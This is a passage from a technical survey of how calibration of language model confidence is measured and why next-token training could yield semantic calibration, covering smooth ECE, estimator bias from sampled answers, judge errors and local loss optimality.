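Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list four desirable properties of a measure of approximate calibration. It should preserve what makes calibration useful for decisions, be efficient to estimate from samples, change little when the predictions change little, and extend beyond yes/no outcomes. They conclude that ECE has only the first property and that no known measure has all four. The fourth matters less for confidence calibration, because the top class is either right or wrong however many classes a question has.

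### Smoothing and the distance from calibration

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a kernel, a bell curve that spreads each question's error over nearby confidences. If $c_i$ is the confidence on question $i$ and $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their measure is

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(a_i - c_i) \right| dt.$$

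$K_\sigma(t, c_i)$ is the height at $t$ of a bell curve centred on $c_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, called the bandwidth. Any part of the curve below 0 or above 1 folds back into $[0, 1]$. Errors of opposite sign cancel if they occur at nearly the same confidence, but not if their confidences differ by much more than $\sigma$. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the errors almost entirely cancel, and smECE is about 0.008 at a bandwidth of 0.05.

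Judging whether 0.008 is a better answer than 0.499 requires a standard that does not depend on bins or kernels. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. Błasiok and Nakkiran use a closely related quantity, dCE, which depends only on the pairs of confidence and outcome. It is the smallest average movement (a Wasserstein distance) that makes the distribution of these pairs perfectly calibrated. In the example, dCE is at most 0.001 because moving every confidence back to 0.5 gives perfect calibration.

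The two quantities bound each other:

$$\text{dCE} - \sigma \;\le\; \text{smECE}_\sigma \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)\,\text{dCE}.$$

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove the left-hand inequality by showing that some random adjustment of the confidences makes them perfectly calibrated while moving them by at most $\text{smECE}_\sigma + \sigma$ on average. The right-hand inequality holds because a perfectly calibrated distribution has a smECE of 0, and moving a distribution by an average distance $d$ changes its smECE by at most $(1 + 1/\sigma)d$.

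Nakkiran and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at 0.05, which makes smECE behave like a smoothed version of binned ECE with bins 0.05 wide. The factor on the right is then 21. A measured smECE of 0.03 implies a dCE of at most 0.08 and at least 0.0014, so it rules out severe miscalibration without saying much about how close to perfect the model is. (The bound applies to the distribution of measured confidences, and ignores errors in measuring them.)

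The original version of smECE has no fixed bandwidth. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains that the software searches for the bandwidth that equals the resulting smECE. Putting $\sigma = \text{smECE}$ into the left-hand inequality shows that dCE is then at most twice smECE. Nakkiran and colleagues instead fixed the bandwidth at 0.05, accepting a slightly weaker guarantee to make their figures easier to interpret and to compare with earlier work. Because smECE never rises as the bandwidth grows, the fixed version gives the same or a lower number than the automatic version when the automatic value is below 0.05, and the same or a higher one when it is above. Figures from the two versions should therefore not be ranked against each other.

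ECE and smECE, like calibration itself, do not measure how informative the confidences are. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A rule that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, and one that set confidence by each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, was 0.25 for the constant rule and 0.17 for the other (lower is better). Reporting the Brier score alongside smECE would show whether a well-calibrated model distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

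### Reading a smoothed reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows where the miscalibration is. Confidence runs along the horizontal axis and accuracy up the vertical one, and the smoothed version draws a line whose height at confidence $c$ is a weighted average of the outcomes nearby:

$$\hat\mu(c) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(c, c_i)\, a_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(c, c_i)}.$$

The model is overconfident where the line runs below the diagonal and underconfident where it runs above. In the diagrams of Nakkiran and colleagues, the line is thicker where there are more questions. A black cross marks the average confidence and average accuracy, and two overlaid grey histograms along the bottom show the confidences of right and wrong answers.

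Model 2's cross would lie exactly on the diagonal, at (0.69, 0.69), but its line would run below the diagonal near 0.9 and above it near 0.6. The cross alone can therefore make a miscalibrated model look well calibrated. A thin stretch of line can make a model look worse calibrated than it is, because a few questions can put that stretch far from the diagonal while adding almost nothing to smECE.

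The line also bends at the ends. For example, a question with a confidence of 1 only has neighbours with lower confidence. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the line for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 would end at about 0.96 instead of 1. smECE avoids this by smoothing the differences $a_i - c_i$, which average zero at every confidence if the model is calibrated.

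### Sampling error in the confidence

Each confidence is an estimate from 50 answers, although we have treated it as known so far. If the top class has a true probability of 0.7, its share of 50 answers has a standard deviation of 0.065, so a share of 0.64 or 0.76 would not be unusual.

This scatter can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.7 on every question and is right 70% of the time. Questions where it gets 40 of the 50 answers have a measured confidence of 0.8, but the model is still right on only 70% of them, so it looks overconfident. It looks underconfident on questions with a measured confidence of 0.6. Even with unlimited questions, binned ECE is about 0.05 and smECE, at a bandwidth of 0.05, is about 0.04, although the true error is zero. Real test sets have a range of confidences, and the effect is weaker if they are spread evenly,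 because the questions at each measured confidence then include some with lower true confidence and some with higher, which offset each other.

The largest share is also biased upwards. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, one will usually appear in more than half of the samples by chance, and its share becomes the measured confidence. The expected value of that share is 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50, while the true confidence is 0.50. Averaging over more questions does not remove this bias, because taking the largest share tends to overestimate the confidence on each one.

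### Choosing on one set of samples and measuring on another

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, analyse this bias and test a way around it. They call their framework Sem-ECE, and it has two estimators of the top class's probability. Sem1 is the ordinary one, which Nakkiran and colleagues also use. It takes a block $N$ of $n$ samples and reports the largest share:

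$$\hat c_1 = \max_k \hat\pi_N(k),$$

where $\hat\pi_N(k)$ is the share of class $k$ in the block. Sem2 uses block $N$ only to choose the winning class, $\hat z_N$, and then measures that class's share in a separate block $E$:

$$\hat c_2 = \hat\pi_E(\hat z_N).$$

The samples in $E$ are not used to choose the winner, so $\hat c_2$ is an unbiased estimate of the chosen class's probability. But sometimes the runner-up wins in block $N$, and Sem2 then estimates the runner-up's probability, which is lower than that of the true top class. Sem2 is therefore biased downwards as an estimate of semantic confidence, while Sem1 is biased upwards.

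The size of both biases depends on the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the top two classes. The table gives the exact expected values when there are only two classes.

| True probabilities | Sem1 from 25 samples | Sem2 from 25 + 25 samples | Sem1 from 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.581 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.590 | 0.519 | 0.570 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.605 |
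| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

When the top classes are equally likely, Sem2 has no bias, because it doesn't matter which one it picks. When one class is far ahead, both estimators have almost no bias, because they almost always pick the right class. Between these extremes, with 25 samples in each block, Sem2 is closer when the true value is 0.55 (0.031 too low, against 0.040 too high for Sem1), but Sem1 is closer when it is 0.60 (0.017 too high, against 0.031 too low for Sem2).

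Wang and colleagues generalise this pattern with a standardised margin,

$$\tilde m = \Delta \sqrt{n/p},$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin and $p$ is the combined probability of the top two classes. It expresses the margin in units of its sampling error. To leading order, the biases are

$$\text{Sem1: } +\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\,\big[\varphi(\tilde m) - \tilde m\,\Phi(-\tilde m)\big], \qquad \text{Sem2: } -\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\;\tilde m\,\Phi(-\tilde m),$$

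where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The two are equal in size at $\tilde m \approx 0.61$. Below that point Sem1 has the larger bias, and above it Sem2 does. When $\tilde m^2$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes, both biases become very small, and they vanish exponentially as the samples or the margin increase.

For an overconfident model, the difference between Sem1 and Sem2 depends on the margin. With $n = 50$ and nearly all the probability on two classes, Sem2 gives a lower calibration error than Sem1, and one closer to the true error, when the margin is below 0.087. Between 0.087 and about 0.2, Sem2 still gives the lower error, but it is further from the true error than Sem1 is. Above about 0.2, the two estimators practically agree. The 0.2 boundary is for the numbers of classes that Wang and colleagues observed.

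In the middle regime, a lower measured error is not always more accurate. Suppose the two classes have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on a group of questions, and the chosen answer is right 45% of the time. The true error is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. With 25 samples per block, Sem1 gives 0.167 and Sem2 gives 0.119, so Sem2 gives the lower error but is further from the true value. If the chosen answer is right 75% of the time, the model is underconfident by 0.15 and the order reverses, with Sem1 giving 0.133 and Sem2 giving 0.181. Sem1's upward bias in confidence makes underconfidence look smaller, so one can't correct a published Sem1 error without knowing whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

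The proof that Sem2 is closer to the true error below the first boundary uses the accuracy of the chosen answers for both the true and the measured errors. This is a limitation because choosing the runner-up also changes how often the answer is right, and the theorem does not include that effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on five commercial models and three sets of questions, with 50 answers to each question. As they increased the number of answers used from 10 to 50, Sem1's error fell and Sem2's rose towards a common value on all three sets. For questions with a margin near 0.087, the theory predicts a gap of 0.047 between the two, and they measured 0.053 to 0.055. This supports the theory's account of how the estimators differ, but it can't show which is closer to the true error, because nobody knows the true error of a real model.

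Their comparison also gives the two estimators different sample sizes. Sem1 uses all 50 answers, while Sem2 divides them into halves of 25 and averages over ten random divisions. Repeating the division reduces the scatter, but Sem2 still chooses each winning class from only 25 answers. The last column of the table shows the effect. At 0.55, Sem1 with 50 samples is 0.020 too high, while Sem2 is 0.031 too low. Sem2 was closer when both estimators chose from 25 answers. In the two-class case, giving Sem1 all 50 answers lowers the margin up to which Sem2 has the smaller bias from 0.087 to roughly 0.075.

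The choice of estimator changed the measured error over a full question set by no more than 0.02. That is a small change for the models tested here, whose errors were 0.17 or higher, but it would matter much more for a model with a measured error of 0.03.

Using a limited number of questions adds a different kind of error that more answers per question cannot remove. Wang and colleagues estimated this error by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new sets of questions at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the results each time. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, they used the 466 questions available for all five models. The gap between the Sem1 and Sem2 errors was in the expected direction for every model, but for four of the five, the 95% interval did not always exclude zero.

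### Errors in sorting the answers

The statistics above assume that the judge groups the answers correctly. Wrongly merging two classes can raise the largest share but never lower it, so it tends to make a model look more confident than it is. Wrongly splitting a class has the opposite effect. If the judge had kept "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" apart, the confidence in Hendrix's birthplace would have been 0.62 instead of 0.86. A model that is calibrated at 0.86 on questions of this kind would then look underconfident by 24 percentage points.

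The rules for canonical forms can also merge answers that mean different things. Keeping only the most precise part of a place name turns both "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" into "Portland". A model that divides its answers evenly between the two cities then has a confidence of 1. If the same rule is applied to the reference answer, either city counts as correct. Confidence and accuracy rise together, so the model can appear well calibrated even though it cannot tell which city is right.

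A more basic difficulty is that pairwise judgements may not sort the answers into consistent classes. Suppose a model is asked 50 times when the Second World War ended, and answers "1945" 20 times, "August 1945" 16 times and "May 1945" 14 times. A judge may reasonably accept that "1945" agrees with each of the other two, but not that they agree with each other. Agreement is then not transitive, so the classes depend on how the software assembles them. If it compares each answer with the first member of every existing class and "1945" comes first, all 50 answers share one class, with a confidence of 1. If "August 1945" comes first, "1945" joins it and "May 1945" forms a separate class, so the largest class has a confidence of 0.72. If "May 1945" comes first, "1945" joins that class instead, and the confidence is 0.68.

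A clustering procedure can put the same string into different classes depending on which other answers it is compared with and in what order. The formal definition doesn't allow this, because the collapsing function $B$ assigns each string to exactly one class, given the question. In such cases, the procedure only approximates $B$.

The grouping also depends on what the judge is asked. Kuhn and colleagues used two-way entailment, which groups two answers together if each implies the other, as determined by a smaller classifier trained for that task. "August 1945" implies "1945" but not the reverse, so this test, applied correctly, separates them. True two-way entailment is also transitive, though a classifier's outputs may not be. Nakkiran and colleagues ask their judge whether two responses give the same answer, a looser test that could merge the two dates. Xia and colleagues also used a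 language model as the judge instead of the entailment classifier. The stricter test suits questions that ask for a date, but the looser one is a better fit when the reference answer gives only a year.

Errors in sorting answers into classes probably also vary with the kind of question. The mathematics procedure has no judge, so any equivalence that the string rules miss, such as between a fraction and a decimal, splits a class and lowers the measured confidence. Trivia answers do go through a judge, which can wrongly merge different answers or separate equivalent ones. A difference in measured calibration between mathematics and trivia may therefore come partly from sorting errors. Comparing answer styles within a single dataset raises the same problem, because Qwen is used to put full sentences into canonical form but isn't used for short answers.

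Marking errors directly affect measured accuracy. If the judge fails to recognise 5% of right answers, a model that is calibrated at 0.9 appears to be right only 85.5% of the time, so it looks overconfident by 4.5 percentage points. That is larger than the bias from sampling in most of the cases above, and drawing more answers does not reduce it. Wang and colleagues use OpenAI's gpt-5.4 as their judge. They write that marking free-form answers typically requires human annotation or a validated automatic judge, but they report no check of their own judge against human labels. Having people check a few hundred pairs, drawn separately from each dataset and style of answer, would show how much of a measured error could come from the judge.

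## The theory of why next-token training could produce semantic calibration

It is not obvious why a base model would be semantically calibrated, because pretraining scores the model one token at a time. At each position in a training text, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. Training lowers the average of this loss, which has no term for answers or their meanings.

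The token losses do add up to a loss on the whole answer, because a string's probability is the product of its token probabilities:

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

A model that minimised this loss with no limit on its form would give every string its true frequency after each prompt, and would therefore be calibrated for every rule $B$. Real models can't reach that minimum. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". To continue it correctly, a model has to factor the number, and most researchers assume this is intractable for a product of two large enough random primes. A useful explanation of calibration therefore has to hold for models far from the best possible loss.

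### Local loss optimality

Minimising the loss within a limited family of models does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes/no data. The "no" points are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the "yes" points from −1 to 3. Where they overlap, between −1 and 1, half of the points are "yes". But the best-fitting curve rises steadily through the overlap, so it gives some points there a probability of 0.7 when only half of them are "yes". Predicting 0.5 for every point would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

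Replacing every prediction of 0.7 with 0.5 would lower the loss further. Logistic regression can't make that change, because the result would no longer be a logistic curve.

Błasiok and colleagues build on this observation to show that a yes/no predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions lowers the expected loss. This holds for any strictly proper loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, for which the expected loss is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. For example, if events with a prediction of 0.7 happen 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. If they happen 70% of the time, no replacement lowers it.

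This property is called local loss optimality because it involves comparing a model only with adjusted versions of itself. A model can have it even if a very different model would have a much lower loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the criterion to language models. This is difficult because a language model doesn't output its semantic confidence as a number that one could replace, so any adjustment has to change the probabilities of the strings themselves.

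### Reweighting the top class

Write $c$ for the model's confidence on a question, $\pi_x(k^*)$. An adjustment is a function $\tau$ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence. It multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, leaves the other strings alone, and then rescales everything to sum to 1:

$$\tilde p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(s \mid x)\, e^{w_x(s)}}{\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid x)\, e^{w_x(s')}}, \qquad w_x(s) = \tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}\{B_x(s) = k^*\}.$$

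Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. It keeps the phrasings within a class in the same proportions, so if "Canberra" was twice as likely as "It's Canberra." before, it still is afterwards. It multiplies the odds of the top class, $c/(1-c)$, by $e^{\tau}$.

$\mathcal{W}_B$ is the set of all such adjustments, one for each function $\tau$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated on $D$ if and only if no adjustment in $\mathcal{W}_B$ lowers its expected cross-entropy loss on $D$.

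Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in its top class on each of 100 questions, and that class is right on 60 of them. The model's odds for the top class are 0.7/0.3 and should be 0.6/0.4, so they need to be multiplied by 0.643, or $e^{-0.44}$. Multiplying the top class's probability by this factor lowers it from 0.70 to 0.45, while the other classes keep their combined 0.30. Dividing both by the new total of 0.75 gives 0.60 and 0.40.

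On the 60 questions where the top class is right, the loss rises by 0.154 nats per question, because the reference string is now less likely. On the other 40, it falls by 0.288 nats per question. The total loss over the 100 questions falls by 2.26 nats, or about 0.023 nats per question. The adjustment doesn't require the model to identify which 40 answers are wrong or what the right answers are.

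### Proof of the equivalence

Let $a$ be 1 if the top class is right and 0 otherwise. The adjustment multiplies the reference string by $e^{\tau}$ if $a = 1$ and by 1 if $a = 0$, and the rescaling divides it by $1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}$. If we apply only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the adjustment, the average change in loss is

$$L(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - c + c\,e^{\varepsilon \tau(c)}\big) - \varepsilon\,\tau(c)\,a\big].$$

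With $\varepsilon = 0$ nothing changes, so $L(0) = 0$. The slope at that point is

$$L'(0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(c)\,(c - a)\big].$$

Suppose first that no adjustment lowers the loss. The family contains every fraction of an adjustment and also its reverse, so $L(\varepsilon)$ cannot be negative for small $\varepsilon$ on either side of 0. The slope at 0 is therefore zero for every function $\tau$. Let $\tau(c) = 1$ wherever the model is overconfident at confidence $c$, and $\tau(c) = -1$ wherever it is underconfident. The slope is then the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Since this average is zero, the gap must be zero at every confidence that occurs, and the model is calibrated.

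For the other direction, suppose the model is calibrated. Then $c - a$ averages zero at each confidence, and so does $\tau(c)(c - a)$, because $\tau(c)$ is the same for every question with that confidence. The slope is therefore zero for every $\tau$. The function $L$ is also convex (its graph curves upwards or is straight), so it is lowest where its slope is zero. Even the full adjustment, with $\varepsilon = 1$, therefore cannot lower the loss.

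Convexity also means that if an adjustment beyond the limits of −1 and 1 on $\tau$ would lower the loss, a fraction of it small enough to fit within those limits would too.

The condition that the slope is zero for every $\tau$ is a case of weighted calibration, which Nakkiran and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum. In general, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle \tilde y - p_x,\, w(x, p_x)\rangle\big] = 0$$

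for every weight function $w$ in a chosen family, where $\tilde y - p_x$ is the list of errors in the string probabilities and the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Different families of weights give different kinds of calibration. One of them guarantees that if we list a model's most likely answers until their probabilities reach 90%, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

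Nakkiran and colleagues state their general theorem for any family of weights, but the first half of the proof works only if the family includes small and reversed versions of each adjustment, as $\mathcal{W}_B$ does.

### How much a miscalibrated model loses

The curvature of $L$ determines how much the loss can be reduced. At each confidence, the second derivative of $L$ is the variance of the weight $w_x$ under the partly adjusted model. The weight is $\tau$ on the top class and 0 elsewhere. If the top class has probability $q$, the variance is $\tau^2 q(1-q)$, which is at most $\tau^2/4$.

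In the example, an adjustment by $t$ therefore changes the loss by at most

$$0.1\,t + \tfrac{1}{8}t^2,$$

which is lowest at $t = -0.4$, where it equals −0.02. This guarantees a saving of at least 0.02 nats a question, slightly less than the 0.023 computed directly.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general bound for any proper loss with a smoothness constant $\lambda$, and use $\lambda = 1/4$ for cross-entropy. For the adjustments in $\mathcal{W}_B$, it becomes

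$$2\,\text{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \text{largest saving} \;\le\; 4\,\text{ECE},$$

where ECE is the calibration error without bins and the adjustments may range from −4 to 4. They quote 1/4 as a general property of the function behind softmax, but its use here depends on the two-valued weight. A weight that can be anywhere from −1 to 1 can have a variance of 1, so a family of such weights would need a larger constant.

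Correcting a model's confidence reduces its loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the calibration error. A model with 70% confidence and 67% accuracy could reduce its loss by only 0.002 nats per question, about a tenth of the reduction possible at 60% accuracy. Training pressure against small errors is therefore weak, and the theory explains why a model has no large calibration error better than it explains why the error would be exactly zero.

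$\mathcal{W}_B$ also contains adjustments that no network is likely to learn, such as one that raises the top class at a confidence of 0.700 and lowers it at 0.701. For yes/no predictors, Błasiok and colleagues allow only adjustments that change gradually with the prediction, because a network can carry them out with few extra layers. They prove that the amount by which these adjustments can reduce the loss bounds the smooth calibration error from above and below. That error is linearly related to the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, which is also the standard that justifies smECE. A model whose loss cannot be reduced by any gradual adjustment must therefore be close to a calibrated one, although it can still fail the exact definition at individual confidences.

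### From strings to tokens

The adjustment multiplies whole strings, but a language model can change only its next-token probabilities. Suppose it is considering a particular next token, and let $g$ be the chance that the answer will end in the top class if that token comes next. Of the possible continuations, weighted by probability, a share $g$ must be multiplied by $e^{\tau}$ and the rest stay the same. Their total changes by the factor $g e^{\tau} + (1 - g)$, so the adjusted probability is

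$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g\big],$$

where $z_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $z_i$ is the next token, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a model has four possible answers to the question about Australia: "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.30, "Sydney" with 0.20 and "The capital is Sydney" with 0.10. Its confidence in Canberra is 0.70, and $e^{\tau}$ is again 0.643. The first token's probabilities change as follows.

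| First token | Old probability | Chance $g$ of ending at Canberra | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.732 | 0.390 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.267 |

The probability of "The" falls by less than that of "Canberra" because a quarter of the sentences that begin with "The" end in Sydney. After "The capital is", the same formula lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.75 to 0.659. The total probability of Canberra is then 0.343 + 0.390 × 0.659 = 0.60, as intended.

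Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit of fixed depth can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original token probabilities, the confidence $c$ and the values of $g$. The hard part is obtaining $c$ and $g$. One could estimate them by sampling many complete answers, as in the measurement procedure, but a model computes its next-token probabilities without sampling any continuations, so its network has to be able to compute both quantities from the question and the answer so far.

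### The self-prediction conjecture

Nakkiran and colleagues base their central conjecture on this requirement. They propose that a model trained with cross-entropy loss on $D$ will be B-confidence-calibrated on $D$ if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes. For semantic calibration, the model must be able to predict, before generating a particular phrasing, how likely it is to give an answer that means "Paris".

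The prediction concerns the model's own answers, which may be wrong. A model that answers "Sydney" 70% of the time satisfies the condition if it can predict that 70%. Testing the condition therefore requires no reference answers, although calibration depends on them. Training uses the reference answers to determine whether the 70% should be higher or lower. Self-prediction only lets the model apply that correction to the right questions.

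The conjecture simplifies the token-level result in two ways. First, it requires a prediction only before the first token, although the formula uses $g$ at every token. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the first prediction to be the hardest because each later token reveals more of the answer. Second, it requires the model to predict the whole distribution over classes, although the adjustment needs only the top class and its probability. "Easy to learn" has no formal definition, so their experiments measure it by how well a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to the model, can learn the prediction.

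A chain of thought makes it harder for a model to predict its own answers. A model may be able to predict the likely answers to a short factual question immediately, but it usually can't predict the result of ten lines of arithmetic before working through them. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues give this as the intuitive reason why reasoning breaks calibration.

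The problem remains after the model finishes reasoning. Once a chain of thought has arrived at 72, the model can predict that it is about to write 72, so $g$ is easy to compute if 72 is the top class. But whether 72 is the top class, and with what confidence, depends on the answers that all the other possible chains of thought would have reached, and those chains are not in the model's context.

The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition for calibration, so a model that can't predict its own answers may still be calibrated. The conjecture covers only training with cross-entropy, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers but not training on preferences or rewards.

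### Evidence for each step

The full argument has three steps and an assumption about the data, with very different levels of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own classes, it can easily learn to reweight the top class | Proof that a small circuit can represent the reweighting, given $c$ and $g$, but no proof that training would find it |
| If a reweighting is easy to learn, a trained model has no loss left to save with it | Proof of a related result for yes/no predictors that minimise the loss, but none for language models or practical training |
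| If no reweighting of the top class saves loss, the model is calibrated, and the reverse | Full proof |
| The test questions resemble the training data | Assumption |

The related result in the second row comes from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). It concerns networks of $n$ nodes that predict yes/no outcomes. A smaller network of $k$ nodes takes each input and the large network's prediction, and outputs a number between −1 and 1 meant to correlate with the prediction's error. For all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, if the large network has nearly the lowest loss possible at its size, no $k$-node network's output has a correlation much above $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with the error.

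The proof attaches the small network to the large one. If the small network's output correlates with the large network's prediction error by more than the limit, adding a multiple of that output to the prediction reduces the squared loss by more than $\alpha$. The combined network has only slightly more nodes than the original. But the best achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it cannot drop by $\alpha$ very often. At most sizes, the extra nodes would reduce the best achievable loss by less than $\alpha$, so a network with such an error could not have been close to the best for its size.

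With $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, there are at most 10,200 unlucky sizes, and elsewhere the remaining correlation is at most about 0.1. A size picked at random from the first ten million has roughly a 0.1% chance of being unlucky. This is strong evidence that loss minimisation and calibration are compatible in large networks. It is weaker evidence about training, because the theorem assumes that someone has found a network with nearly minimal loss. Błasiok and colleagues say the theorem does not yet apply to stochastic gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks.

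For practical training, the argument is informal. In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues argue that a developer could remove a simple calibration error by adding a few layers and continuing to train, so such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain in a state-of-the-art model. They also suggest that correcting the predictions may be a simple update for gradient descent in a deep enough network, in which case gradient descent would have made it before training ended.

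The easy gain must be measured on new data, not only on the training data. Earlier image classifiers, including those that Guo and colleagues found to be badly calibrated in 2017, fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so they could have no easy gain left on those examples and still be overconfident on new images. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue while the held-out loss gets worse. This one condition accounts for both the good calibration of language models and the poor calibration of those classifiers, but the explanation came after the results were known.

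### Several datasets at once

Strictly, the theory implies calibration only on the distribution that the model was trained on, and models are not pretrained solely on trivia questions. To apply the theory to test sets, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on each one. The prompts, including their instructions and worked examples, must also be reasonably typical of the training data.

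A more careful version of the theory, given only in outline, covers several datasets. Suppose $D$ is a mixture of separate parts, such as trivia and arithmetic. Calibration on each part is a form of multicalibration. It is equivalent to local loss optimality on the mixture for a larger family of adjustments, in which $\tau$ can depend on the part as well as on the confidence.

The earlier model, whose confidence is always 0.7, gets 50% of the trivia questions and 90% of the arithmetic questions right, so it is calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. No adjustment based on confidence alone can lower its loss. An adjustment that can distinguish the groups would lower the confidence to 0.5 on trivia and raise it to 0.9 on arithmetic, reducing the loss by an average of 0.10 nats per question. The model therefore needs to predict its own answers and also recognise the kind of question, which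 is easy for trivia and arithmetic.

Calibration would be harder on a set of ordinary trivia questions filtered to keep only those that another model got wrong. These questions might look like all the others, in which case a model couldn't lower its confidence on just those questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues also require each test set to correspond to a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, because correcting errors on a small part barely lowers the overall loss. If trivia questions made up one in 100,000 training examples, correcting a 10-point error on them would lower the loss by only about two ten-millionths of a nat per example. How large the part must be is an open question. A correction that also helps on many related texts would be more likely to be learned than one that helps on a single test set.

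### Full calibration and common misconceptions

The equivalence extends to full B-calibration, which covers the probability of every class, but it requires a larger family of adjustments. These can give each class its own weight, depending on the model's whole distribution over classes. The token-level formula also extends, with $1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)g$ replaced by a sum over all the classes, each with its own weight and its own chance of being the final answer.

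The argument does not extend to full calibration, because the set of possible adjustments is too large to learn from data, so we can't claim that training removes the easy gains. If we round probabilities to multiples of 0.05, an adjustment for confidence calibration needs at most 20 numbers, one for each confidence. An adjustment for full calibration with ten classes needs ten numbers for each of about 10 million rounded distributions, most of which would never occur in training.

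Nakkiran and colleagues give TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose reference answers are always true, as an example of a test outside the theory. Suppose 70% of the training texts that answer a certain kind of question repeat a misconception and 30% give the truth. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible loss on those texts and is calibrated against them. On such a test, though, its top class for these questions has a confidence of 0.7 and is always wrong. Moving probability to the truth would improve the model's calibration on the test but raise its training loss.

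The theory therefore connects confidence with what the training texts contain, and with truth only where those texts are usually right. It allows either good or poor calibration on TruthfulQA, so the good results of Kadavath and colleagues with lettered options don't contradict it. For the same reason, the test provides no evidence for or against the theory. Using the exception fairly would require a way to decide whether a test resembles the training data before measuring calibration on it.

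### Text that small networks cannot distinguish

Cao and Vempala later proved a related theorem about recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a limited memory forward. The theorem concerns whether a smaller network, called a distinguisher, can tell $k$ tokens of the model's output from the $k$ tokens that really follow the same opening. If one trains networks of slightly increasing size to minimal next-token loss, and stops when the loss barely improves from one size to the next, then probably no distinguisher up to a chosen size can tell the final network's output from the real text.

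The proof also uses exponential tilting. If a distinguisher $d$ outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, by a margin $\alpha$, then multiplying the probability of each block of $k$ tokens by $e^{-\alpha d}$ and rescaling lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4$ per block, the same quadratic relationship as in the calibration bound. A slightly larger network could do this reweighting itself, so if increasing the model's size barely lowers its loss, no such gain can remain.

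Their theorem is about text in general, but it has a plausible consequence for calibration. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 when the model's confidence on a question is 0.7 and the answer that follows belongs to the model's top class. On questions with that confidence, it outputs 1 for 70% of the model's own answers. If the top class is right only 60% of the time, it outputs 1 for 60% of the reference answers, and the difference distinguishes the model's answers from the reference answers. A model that fools this distinguisher can't have a large error of that kind on common questions.

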